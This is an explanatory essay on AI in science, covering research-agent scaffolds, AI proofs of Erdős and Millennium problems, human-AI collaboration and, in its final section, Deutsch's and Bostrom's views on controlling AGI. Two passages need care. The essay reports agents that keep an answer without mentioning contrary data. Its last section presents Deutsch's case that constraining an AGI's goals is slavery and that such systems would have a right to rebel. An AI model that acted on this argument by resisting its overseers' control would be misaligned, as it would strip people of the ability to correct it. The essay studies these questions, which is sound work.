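A stricter procedure might help agents that neglect their evidence when left to themselves. In Ríos-García and colleagues' statistical analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained differences in success. The *scaffold*, the program that turns a language model into an agent, accounted for only 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds can't repair the reasoning. But they compared only two scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model wrote down its actions, and neither required an agent to revise anything.

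Their other evidence is stronger. They gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including its reasoning and results. This helped with routine procedures, but on tasks that required testing hypotheses, it helped only when the agents received nearly the whole solution. Good examples were therefore not enough, though an agent does not have to follow an example the way it has to follow a rule.

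Takahara and Mizoguchi introduced such rules in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026). Their agent keeps a register of hypotheses and assigns each one a probability. It can change a probability only by attaching evidence, and it can't declare a hypothesis supported if its probability is below 0.8, or refuted if it is above 0.2. The agent was tested on a computer model that estimates the energy of crystals. For each compound in a family, it had to find out which structure the model gives the lowest energy, and why.

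One of the agent's hypotheses was that a pattern arose from the way certain metal atoms distort their surroundings. This hypothesis started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14 after tests. The agent replaced it with a hypothesis about how pairs of metals share electrons, which started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. These two failures led the agent to an exception that became part of its final rule. A comparable agent without the register, also based on GPT-5.5, spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs.

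Part of that contrast follows from the method, which records a change of belief when evidence is attached to the register. Takahara and Mizoguchi compare how the two agents worked, with three runs each, but not whether the register led to better answers. The agent also certifies its own evidence, and it never refuted a hypothesis whose initial confidence was above 0.7. Its confident guesses might have been good, or it might not have tested them hard enough. The final rules correctly predicted structures that the agent had not yet examined, but they consist largely of a main tendency followed by exceptions, which Deutsch would probably consider easy to vary.

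Zhao and colleagues' EvoSCM gives better evidence that a procedure can improve the answers themselves. With five attempts at each simulated world, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in 27% of them without help and in 64% with EvoSCM. Four other methods for improving the agent, including one that revised scientific principles stated in ordinary language, did no better than 27%. So writing beliefs down may not be enough without something like EvoSCM's causal models and checks against earlier results.

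Such procedures can require a model to respond to a refutation, but they still depend on the model to think of a better hypothesis. Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent proposed fewer hypotheses with weaker models, averaging 14.7 per run with GPT-5.5 and 4.0 with GPT-4.1. In one run, GPT-4.1 carried out calculations but never connected the results to any hypothesis.

### Human scientists ignore evidence too

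People, like machines, can be careless with evidence. Most of the students in Wason's 2-4-6 task announced a wrong rule after too few tests. Professional scientists have also kept theories that experiments counted against. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, and did not find the expected effect. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, still believed in the ether and assumed that something was hiding its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to cancel the signal.

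Ríos-García and colleagues judge agents by the standards of science, not against people doing the same tasks, so their figures can't show that agents are more careless than human scientists. A similar analysis of scientists' laboratory notebooks might also find carelessness. It would also be unfair to expect an agent to give up a theory at the first contrary result, since the result may be wrong.

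But Lorentz acknowledged the conflict with the experiment and proposed a specific way to resolve it. Other physicists could criticize his proposal, and Einstein later offered an alternative. Human science can tolerate a lot of stubbornness because scientists publish their results and colleagues check them. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that agents have no equivalent of peer review, replication or a reputation to lose. Scientists could check an agent's work too, but when the agent keeps its original answer without mentioning that the data disagree, its report gives them no reason to look.

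## What AI systems have contributed to science and mathematics

AI systems have also worked on problems that scientists cared about long before the systems existed. To judge the results, it helps to know who chose the problem, who proposed the answer, who tried to find fault with it, and whether people now have an explanation or only a result. Companies rarely report all of this in their announcements, so it also matters whether anyone outside the company has checked.

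### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists long had to work out each shape in the laboratory, for example by X-ray crystallography. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It also compares the chain with related chains from other species, because two positions that tend to change together over evolution probably touch in the folded protein. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, call AlphaFold the most prominent success of AI for science so far, and note that it uses no explicit formula.

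Biologists chose this problem, AlphaFold proposes the protein shapes, and laboratories compare them with measured ones. AlphaFold outputs the finished shape but not the forces and steps that fold the chain into it. DeepMind warned users that it had not validated AlphaFold for the effects of mutations, so they could not rely on it to tell whether a protein would still fold with one amino acid changed, which is about the simplest what-if question one can ask about folding.

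A predicted shape can still help explain something else. If a drug fits a pocket in an enzyme, the pocket is part of the reason the drug blocks the enzyme, however someone found the pocket's shape. The molecular structures DENDRAL proposed explained spectra in the same way. Shalyt and colleagues leave open whether protein folding follows a simple law. They suggest that physicists found simple laws where they could treat large and small scales separately, which is often impossible in chemistry and biology.

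### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, corrected the claim. Bloom pointed out that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions and had not created any itself.

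Bloom then helped design a stricter test, which he and Adamczewski describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It used 68 conjectures still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems, taking only those that would have merited a paper in a high-level journal if a person had solved them. Each AI model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, no internet and no human help. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

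A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in extra attempts, some with larger budgets, but those solutions do not count toward its score. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

| Problem | What Astra proved | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *n* whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums can all be smaller than any chosen fraction of 2ⁿ | 2 of 4 |
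| 74 | Three colors are enough for any graph whose finite parts are close enough to two-colorable | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from *n* whole numbers involve at least a constant times √*n* different primes | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | A graph with enough lines contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, some forbidden pattern limits a graph on *n* points to about *n*^α lines | 1 of 3 |

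Erdős and his colleagues had posed most of the problems, Bloom selected them, Astra found the arguments and Lean checked them. In the first two cases, Astra's results contradicted what Erdős expected. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, when he was 18, concerns sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second set has a smaller largest member. Erdős thought that the largest of *n* such numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the best known sets had reached about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. The agents that Zhang and Li tested often kept a familiar answer when the data contradicted it, but here Lean would have rejected a false proof of the answer Erdős expected.

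Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the crucial intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. Astra must have discovered some such statements within its proofs, since nobody gave it the intermediate steps.

### Whether a correct proof explains

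A reader can follow every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true. Problem 548 is a good test of this because its proof is short. Suppose nine people form three groups of three, and everyone is friends with the other two in their group. There are then nine friendships, but no chain of four friends and no person with three friends. With a tenth friendship, both patterns must appear, however the friendships are arranged. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured the general rule. If *n* people have more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 friendships, those friendships include every possible *tree* (a connected pattern without loops) of *k* people.

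Astra's proof lines the people up in every possible order and counts the friends of whoever stands first. Each person stands first in (*n* − 1)! of the orders and each friendship involves two people, so *m* friendships give a total of 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. An inductive argument, which extends a result from one size to the next, then shows that for any tree *T* of *k* people

2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ *C*(*T*) + (*k* − 2)*n*!

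where *C*(*T*) counts the ways the tree turns up in the line with the first person as its root. If the tree appears nowhere, *C*(*T*) is zero, and dividing by *n*! leaves 2*m*/*n* ≤ *k* − 2. The left side is the average number of friends. Ten friendships among nine people give an average of about 2.2, which is more than 2, so every tree of four people must be there.

This proof explains why chains and stars become unavoidable at the same point. The last term depends on the tree's size but not its shape. In the three groups of three, everyone has exactly two friends, which is the most the inequality allows without a tree of four. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Mathematicians have counted over all orderings since at least the 1960s, so the new idea seems to be the inequality rather than the method of counting. That judgment may change. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that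 mathematicians have not yet properly digested any of the five proofs, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

Readers learn less from some other results. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects people to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a transformation built from polynomials can be undone, and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. A counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, but Shalyt and colleagues describe this one as opaque at first. Researchers later worked backwards from it to a more general, geometric explanation.

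*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematics and that its product is human understanding. By that standard, nothing a machine produced could have value until a person understood it, yet the proof of problem 548 contained its inequality before Bloom read it. It is better to judge a proof by what it lets people do next, and some AI proofs have done well on that measure. Quanta Magazine, evidently describing OpenAI's disproof in May of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, reports that it used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, an example of what Deutsch would call reach.

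### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems attempted, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements by argument, which gives people more to learn from.

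Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), last updated on 29 October, lists 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures as solved, with many of the solutions coming from this release. OpenAI's success rate can't be compared directly with Astra's, because Bloom fixed his list in advance, while nobody outside OpenAI knows which problems its model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked the company to publish them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

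It is unclear who chose the problems. Some were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did some of the work that Litt finds hardest.

Lean proofs accompany about 42% of the main results. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. Sutherland expects that most of the proofs are correct or repairable, but that some contain errors,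 possibly serious ones.

Mathematicians who tried to read the manuscripts had mixed experiences. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it out as a journal editor. Even a correct argument gives specialists at most a result if they can't follow it.

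The computer checks only that a Lean proof establishes the statement in the code, so a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Bloom did this for the statements that Epoch's software had translated, but Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet done it for OpenAI's release.

A related issue affects the model's best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI published in September. Navier–Stokes concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems worth $1 million each. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, which would mean that the computer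 checked a different proof from the one people have been reading.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically sound. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions are extremely accurate. OpenAI appointed five physicists to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they declared themselves satisfied that about a million lines of Lean code correspond to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. The physicist Edward Witten called the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. It builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed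 in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

### Where the ideas came from

The explanation behind an AI system's correct result may already have been in its inputs. In August OpenAI announced ten results by Astra and said that nobody had made progress on the main result in these problems for at least a decade. Scientific American found that experts disagreed after reading the nearly 250-page paper. Two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly. A new combination of published ideas can still be a discovery, but readers can't tell how much is new if the paper leaves out its sources.

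Unpublished ideas are harder to trace. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it.

People can tell how much of an idea is a model's own only if they have a record of what the model was given and what it then tried. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs in the October manuscripts come with even a compressed summary of the model's attempts.

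### Proofs judged by people

People can also judge AI proofs directly, by standards that a computer check does not cover. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project whose organizers used problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published, so no AI system could have read the answers. In the second round, four AI systems wrote proofs in ordinary language, and 30 expert referees assessed the 39 submissions in a double-blind review. Seven of the 10 problems had at least one submission that passed.

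The referees also considered how new each proof was, how clearly it was written and whether it cited earlier work accurately, all of which affect what people can learn from it. These judgments are subjective, and referees have to make them afresh for every new system. Lean rejects a bad proof each time a model submits one, so the model can keep trying without waiting for a referee.

### Whether AI is taking physics backwards

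Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI is repeating the history of physics in reverse. People first found patterns, such as the cycles ancient astronomers used to predict eclipses, then laws like Kepler's, and then theories based on principles, like Einstein's. AI's early successes in physics were programs that found formulas, such as BACON and Eureqa. The most visible recent successes are predictors such as AlphaFold and GraphCast, a DeepMind system that forecasts the weather without representing the equations of fluid flow. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this shift to what researchers have chosen to reward, and do not regard it as inevitable.

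AlphaFold and GraphCast fit this claim, but the claim depends heavily on which successes count as most visible. Shalyt and colleagues themselves mention language models that have found formulas for how particles scatter. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) report that the multi-agent system Denario identified hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of a serious defect. Symmetries are closer to principles than to patterns, but people had told Denario to look for them, and some of its developers co-wrote the paper.

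The proofs fit the claim even less well. One AI system forecasts the weather without using the equations of fluid flow, while another has produced what seems to be a proof about them. Shalyt and colleagues could reply that proving something about equations is mathematics, and that physicists also have to find the right equations. They accept that AI can be creative in mathematics, and cite the unit-distance and Jacobian results as evidence.

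Their narrower claim, that no AI system had successfully introduced a new principle or a new mathematical framework, was easier to defend when they made it in July. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that arithmetic can't efficiently compute some expressions that are easy to define. The next day OpenAI released nine more papers. One claims that the work needed to multiply large square matrices grows as their size to the power 2.25, and that no method can do better. Doubling the size would then multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 7 for Strassen's method. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers that generalize matrices. Computers have checked Anthropic's proof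 of Valiant's conjecture, but there is no public record yet of a full review by mathematicians. If the framework is both new and the model's own, it would be a strong counterexample in mathematics, though there would still be none in physics.

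## How people and AI systems create explanations together

People helped FunSearch find better sets of vectors by noticing a symmetry in one of its programs. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of similar accounts from scientists and sorts them by what the computer contributed.

### Instrument, muse and agent

In the first of Krenn and colleagues' three roles, the computer is a *computational microscope*, which lets people see what experiments can't yet reach. For example, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed previously unknown functions of the sugars attached to it, which behave differently depending on whether the spike is open or closed. Biologists then worked out what this meant for such sugars in general.

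A computer can also be a source of ideas. Chemists used a computer search to find out what ammonia, NH₃, does under high pressure. The search returned alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ rather than densely packed molecules. The chemists explained this surprising result by recognizing a process familiar from acids and bases, in which one molecule passes a hydrogen nucleus to another. This abductive step let them expect the same thing in other cases without running a simulation.

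In the third role, the computer is an *agent of understanding*, which forms the general idea itself and applies it elsewhere. Krenn and colleagues found no example in 2022. Their standard for understanding comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands the seasons can tell that a planet with an upright axis has no seasons without calculating the height of the Sun.

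Krenn and colleagues also propose a test in which a person or machine teaches a theory to a human student, and a referee questions the two separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. But a language model could pass by teaching a textbook theory, so passing would be evidence of creating an explanation only if the theory were new.

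The test needs people for every trial, so nobody can run it thousands of times while training a system. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, therefore ask whether a computer could measure understanding directly. This is one of ten questions they put to philosophers and AI researchers, and several of the others are about whether a computer could measure curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty. Progress on these has been slow. More than a hundred research group leaders rated over 4,000 AI-generated research ideas for the SciMuse project, but Krenn and Champion still can't say what makes an idea interesting.

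Another question is how machines could teach people. It matters in Krenn's own work, where his group uses programs to design physics experiments. One of these programs led to a new way of entangling photons in 2017, but understanding such a design usually took weeks. The group then applied de Regt's criterion to the software. Their next program, Theseus, represents an experiment as a graph and removes every unnecessary part. When Theseus solved a problem about entangling two-state particles, the physicists saw at once why the solution worked and extended it to particles with more states.

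They had less success with gravitational wave detectors. A program found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than existing ones, and calculations confirm this. But after half a year of analysis, the researchers still did not understand why the designs work. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain such results with diagrams, simpler cases and exercises. They know of no practical attempt to build one, and they wonder what would motivate scientists who had become students instead of explorers.

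### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers the best-measured case of new knowledge passing from a machine to people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, although its training included no human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

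They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rates lower. The network turns every position along these lines into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, *v*, that gives a higher total when the concept is present. They looked for the *v* with the fewest and smallest weights that satisfies

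*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected line) for every move *t*

For concepts that describe something to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, for each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating that concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they tested whether each remaining concept could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between human grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000.

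Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts. Each player got three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's continuations and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

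Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, is statistically significant. A cruder check gives weaker evidence. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least eight would have been improvements about 5% of the time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

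The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters. The players may have improved because they learned to look for strange moves, or because the later puzzles were easier. The researchers did run a comparison for the early version of AlphaZero, which learned less from randomly chosen positions than from positions that shared a concept. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions too, but few players are this strong and each puzzle takes them a long time.

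It is also unclear what the players learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to that square. Several moves later it gave up its queen. The sacrifice leaves White better off only because the pawn has advanced; otherwise White would be losing. This explains the bishop's attack by Woodward's standard, because it shows what would have happened without it. But Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. The players seem to have gained a skill, like that of Galileo's gunners, and explanations of single moves, but no general account that they could pass on in words.

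AlphaZero was a muse here and not a teacher. People wrote the method that extracted the concepts, chose the examples and designed the lesson.

### When working together helps

People who work with an AI system often do worse than the system would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) and 0.64 above people alone.

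The effect of combining people and AI depended on the kind of task. When the task was to choose among given options, the combination performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It performed 0.19 standard deviations better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks are easier to divide, with people supplying the idea and AI doing the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the AI system and the person each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice.

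The effect of combining people and AI also depended on which performed better alone. Combining them improved performance by 0.46 when people were better and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same design for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
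| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's mistakes were independent of the system's, a team that always knew whom to believe would score about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, so there was plenty to gain in both tasks. People who could judge birds could also tell when the system had misjudged one, but people who were close to guessing about the reviews had no good way to decide when to overrule it.

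This is discouraging for science, because AI systems are now better than most people at many scientific tasks, and a scientist who can't judge a proof may make it worse by editing it. But the experiments provide little evidence about creating explanations. They included only tasks that people and AI could each attempt alone, and writing a text is not the same as explaining something. They also predate the current models.

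Showing people the AI's reasons made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and suggests this is because most of the experiments never told people whether their answers were right. Combining people and AI tended to help when people got both explanations and feedback, and tended to hurt when they got explanations without feedback. This fits Popper's view that an explanation is useful once people can criticize it. However, the pattern comes from comparing different experiments, and nobody has confirmed it by varying the feedback within one.

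*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a newer review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most reported benefits for teams of people and AI, particularly in diagnosis. But the studies define effectiveness in different ways and usually measure performance on a single task rather than what happened to patients. If the benefit is over doctors alone, it agrees with Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found that people with AI did better than people alone.

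### Producing more and understanding less

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that a research team can get better results and still understand less. They describe how scientists hope to use AI to search and summarize the literature, substitute for data that are hard to collect, analyze data too complex for people, and judge papers and proposals. In each case, scientists may come to trust the system as they would an expert colleague.

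They argue that this trust encourages several illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists mistake the system's understanding of a subject for their own. An illusion of exploratory breadth can arise when, for example, psychologists replace volunteers with a language model that answers questionnaires. They can test thousands of hypotheses in a week and may feel that they have covered the subject, but they have covered only what questionnaires can measure. In the illusion of objectivity, scientists treat an AI system as having no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

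Messeri and Crockett base their argument on the psychology and sociology of knowledge, not on an experiment with scientists who use AI. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026) have since provided data that support part of their concern. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, they used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not.

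Across science as a whole, however, research that used AI covered a narrower range than research that did not. When the researchers placed papers in a mathematical space in which similar papers lie close together, the papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of it. Engagement among scientists, measured by how often papers that build on the same work cite each other, was 22% lower. The researchers think AI draws people toward questions that already have plenty of data. A scientist can therefore gain from a choice that leaves the field studying fewer questions.

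These findings are correlations. Productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, which would explain much of the difference in papers and citations. The narrowing is harder to explain this way, but a contraction of 4.63% is modest, and it may be sensible to concentrate on questions that people can answer. Most of the papers used AI to analyze data. An agent that proposes hypotheses might lead scientists in new directions, as Krenn's programs did when they found designs that physicists had missed.

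Jimenez and colleagues, who favor AI scientists, warn that research groups will use more similar methods if they all consult the same models. They think the problem would be worse if models also judged grant proposals, because the models might score proposals higher for resembling past work. They want people to choose which possibilities matter and create new ways of framing problems, while AI explores what existing ideas already allow. But they worry that people who let AI do the hard work on a problem will lose the ability to do their part. They offer no measurements of either the growing similarity in methods or the loss of ability.

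Another reply to Messeri and Crockett is that scientists have always relied on knowledge that other people hold. Keil's work on the division of cognitive labor supports this, but relying on colleagues works partly because they differ from one another. If thousands of laboratories rely on a few similar models, they are likely to make similar mistakes, and a second opinion is less likely to catch them.

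### Who knows when nobody can follow the whole

Large collaborations raised this question long before AI did. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done all the work, and none had all the evidence. Hardwig suggested that either each author knows the result by trusting the others, without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows it.

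Existing gravitational wave detectors are a similar case. Hundreds of researchers designed them over two or three decades, and probably nobody can explain every part, but somebody can explain each part. The designs that Krenn's program found have no human designer to ask. People can calculate how sensitive a design is, and presumably what would happen if they moved a mirror. They have much of the explanation by Woodward's standard, since they can answer many what-if questions, but they don't understand the designs by de Regt's, because they have to calculate every answer.

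Philosophers disagree about whether the missing understanding could belong to the machine or to the people and the machine together. Popper thought that knowledge can exist in a book nobody has read, so knowledge would not need a knower. Stuart argues that understanding requires skills that someone is responsible for having. He says that having more details available is not enough, just as standing in an archive is not the same as understanding history. On his account, a scientific community can gain understanding by using AI as a tool or a collaborator, but the algorithm itself has none. Krenn and colleagues disagree, and hold that a machine that could teach its theory to an expert would understand it.

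In practice, these positions matter less than what people can still do without the machine. Physicists who learned from Theseus could use its principle to design another experiment, so they now have the explanation themselves. The grandmasters could still find some of AlphaZero's moves. The detector researchers could build any design their program had found, but they could not devise the next one by the same principle.

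There may be no such principle. Krenn and Champion assume that a machine's solution must contain new ideas if it beats everything people have designed. But a search that keeps whatever scores best could also find a detector that works because of many small advantages rather than a single idea. The calculation would then be the whole explanation, and a Teacher AI would have nothing simpler to teach.

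## Whether a system that creates explanations can be made safe

Krenn's programs design detectors because people gave them that goal, and the programs can't question it. A system that could create any explanation might ask whether it had a good reason to design detectors. Deutsch concludes that developers can't make such a system safe by giving it fixed goals, and that trying would be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still have no goal except calculating more digits of pi.

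### Deutsch's case against control

Deutsch's argument starts from the claim that goals are ideas. He describes an AGI's values as "the moral and aesthetic ideas that inform its choices", in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Creative blocks*. A universal explainer could therefore conjecture new goals and criticize the ones it has, as it could with any other ideas.

If so, developers can guarantee that a system will keep a goal only by blocking every train of thought that might lead it to give the goal up. But Deutsch holds that, without running an AGI, nobody can prove from its initial state what it will never think. He also expects a system with only one permitted purpose to cope badly with unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is the long stagnation of prehistory, which he blames on cultures that relied on rewards and punishments.

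Deutsch argues that a system that creates explanations is a person. If Popper was right, everything that thinks creates knowledge in fundamentally the same way, so we need concepts such as culture, disobedience and morality to understand any thinker, whatever its hardware. On this view, making an AGI would be more like raising a child than writing a program. In his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch described attempts to shackle an AGI's thinking as slavery.

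Deutsch thinks safety from AGIs would come from the same things that keep people safe from each other. Fear of punishment isn't the main reason most people keep their promises, and he thinks members of an open society, one that tolerates criticism and dissent, have no inherent tendency to violence. He would give AGIs full human rights and the same place in the culture as people, though he expects some to become criminals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that nobody could punish an AGI, because it could copy itself. Deutsch replies that an AGI would have to share its hardware with any running copy, and that courts could impose fines. He thinks coercion creates enemies. Enslaved AGIs would have a moral right to rebel, and sooner or later some would.

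The comparison with human society is weakest on power. Courts can deal with criminals partly because no criminal is much stronger than everyone else together. Deutsch expects people to speed up their own thinking with the same technology that AGIs run on, which would keep people and AGIs roughly equal. But an AGI could run on fast computers from its first day, while people might need decades to learn how to connect their brains to them.

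His argument also doesn't protect today's AI systems, and he doesn't intend it to. He says that narrowing a present-day program's range of "thoughts" does it no harm. It is hard to know when this stops being true, because he rejects ordinary software tests for thinking. Developers could enslave a person by recognizing an AGI too late, or free a dangerous tool by mistaking it for a person.

Still, he objects to restricting what an AGI can think, and open societies routinely restrict what people can do. Banks lock their vaults, and hospitals limit who can read patients' records. Similar limits on an AGI's access to money, laboratories or computer networks seem compatible with his view, provided people in the same position face them too.

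### Whether understanding a moral argument changes what an agent wants

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

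If David Hume was right that no belief can move anyone to act without a desire, the pi machine could accept a sound argument that taking electricity from a hospital is wrong and keep taking it. Bostrom argues that even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs can motivate action on their own, a strong enough desire for digits of pi could outweigh them. The machine might also plan very well but lack whatever ability people need to grasp moral facts, or work so differently from people that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

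*The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, they would rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows. This objection is stronger against a universal explainer than against a system that only plans. A system that can create any explanation can understand moral ones, if there are any, so Bostrom would have to reply that another desire could override the moral motivation. That reply is still strong, because many people accept that they ought to give more to charity and understand the reasons, but don't give more.

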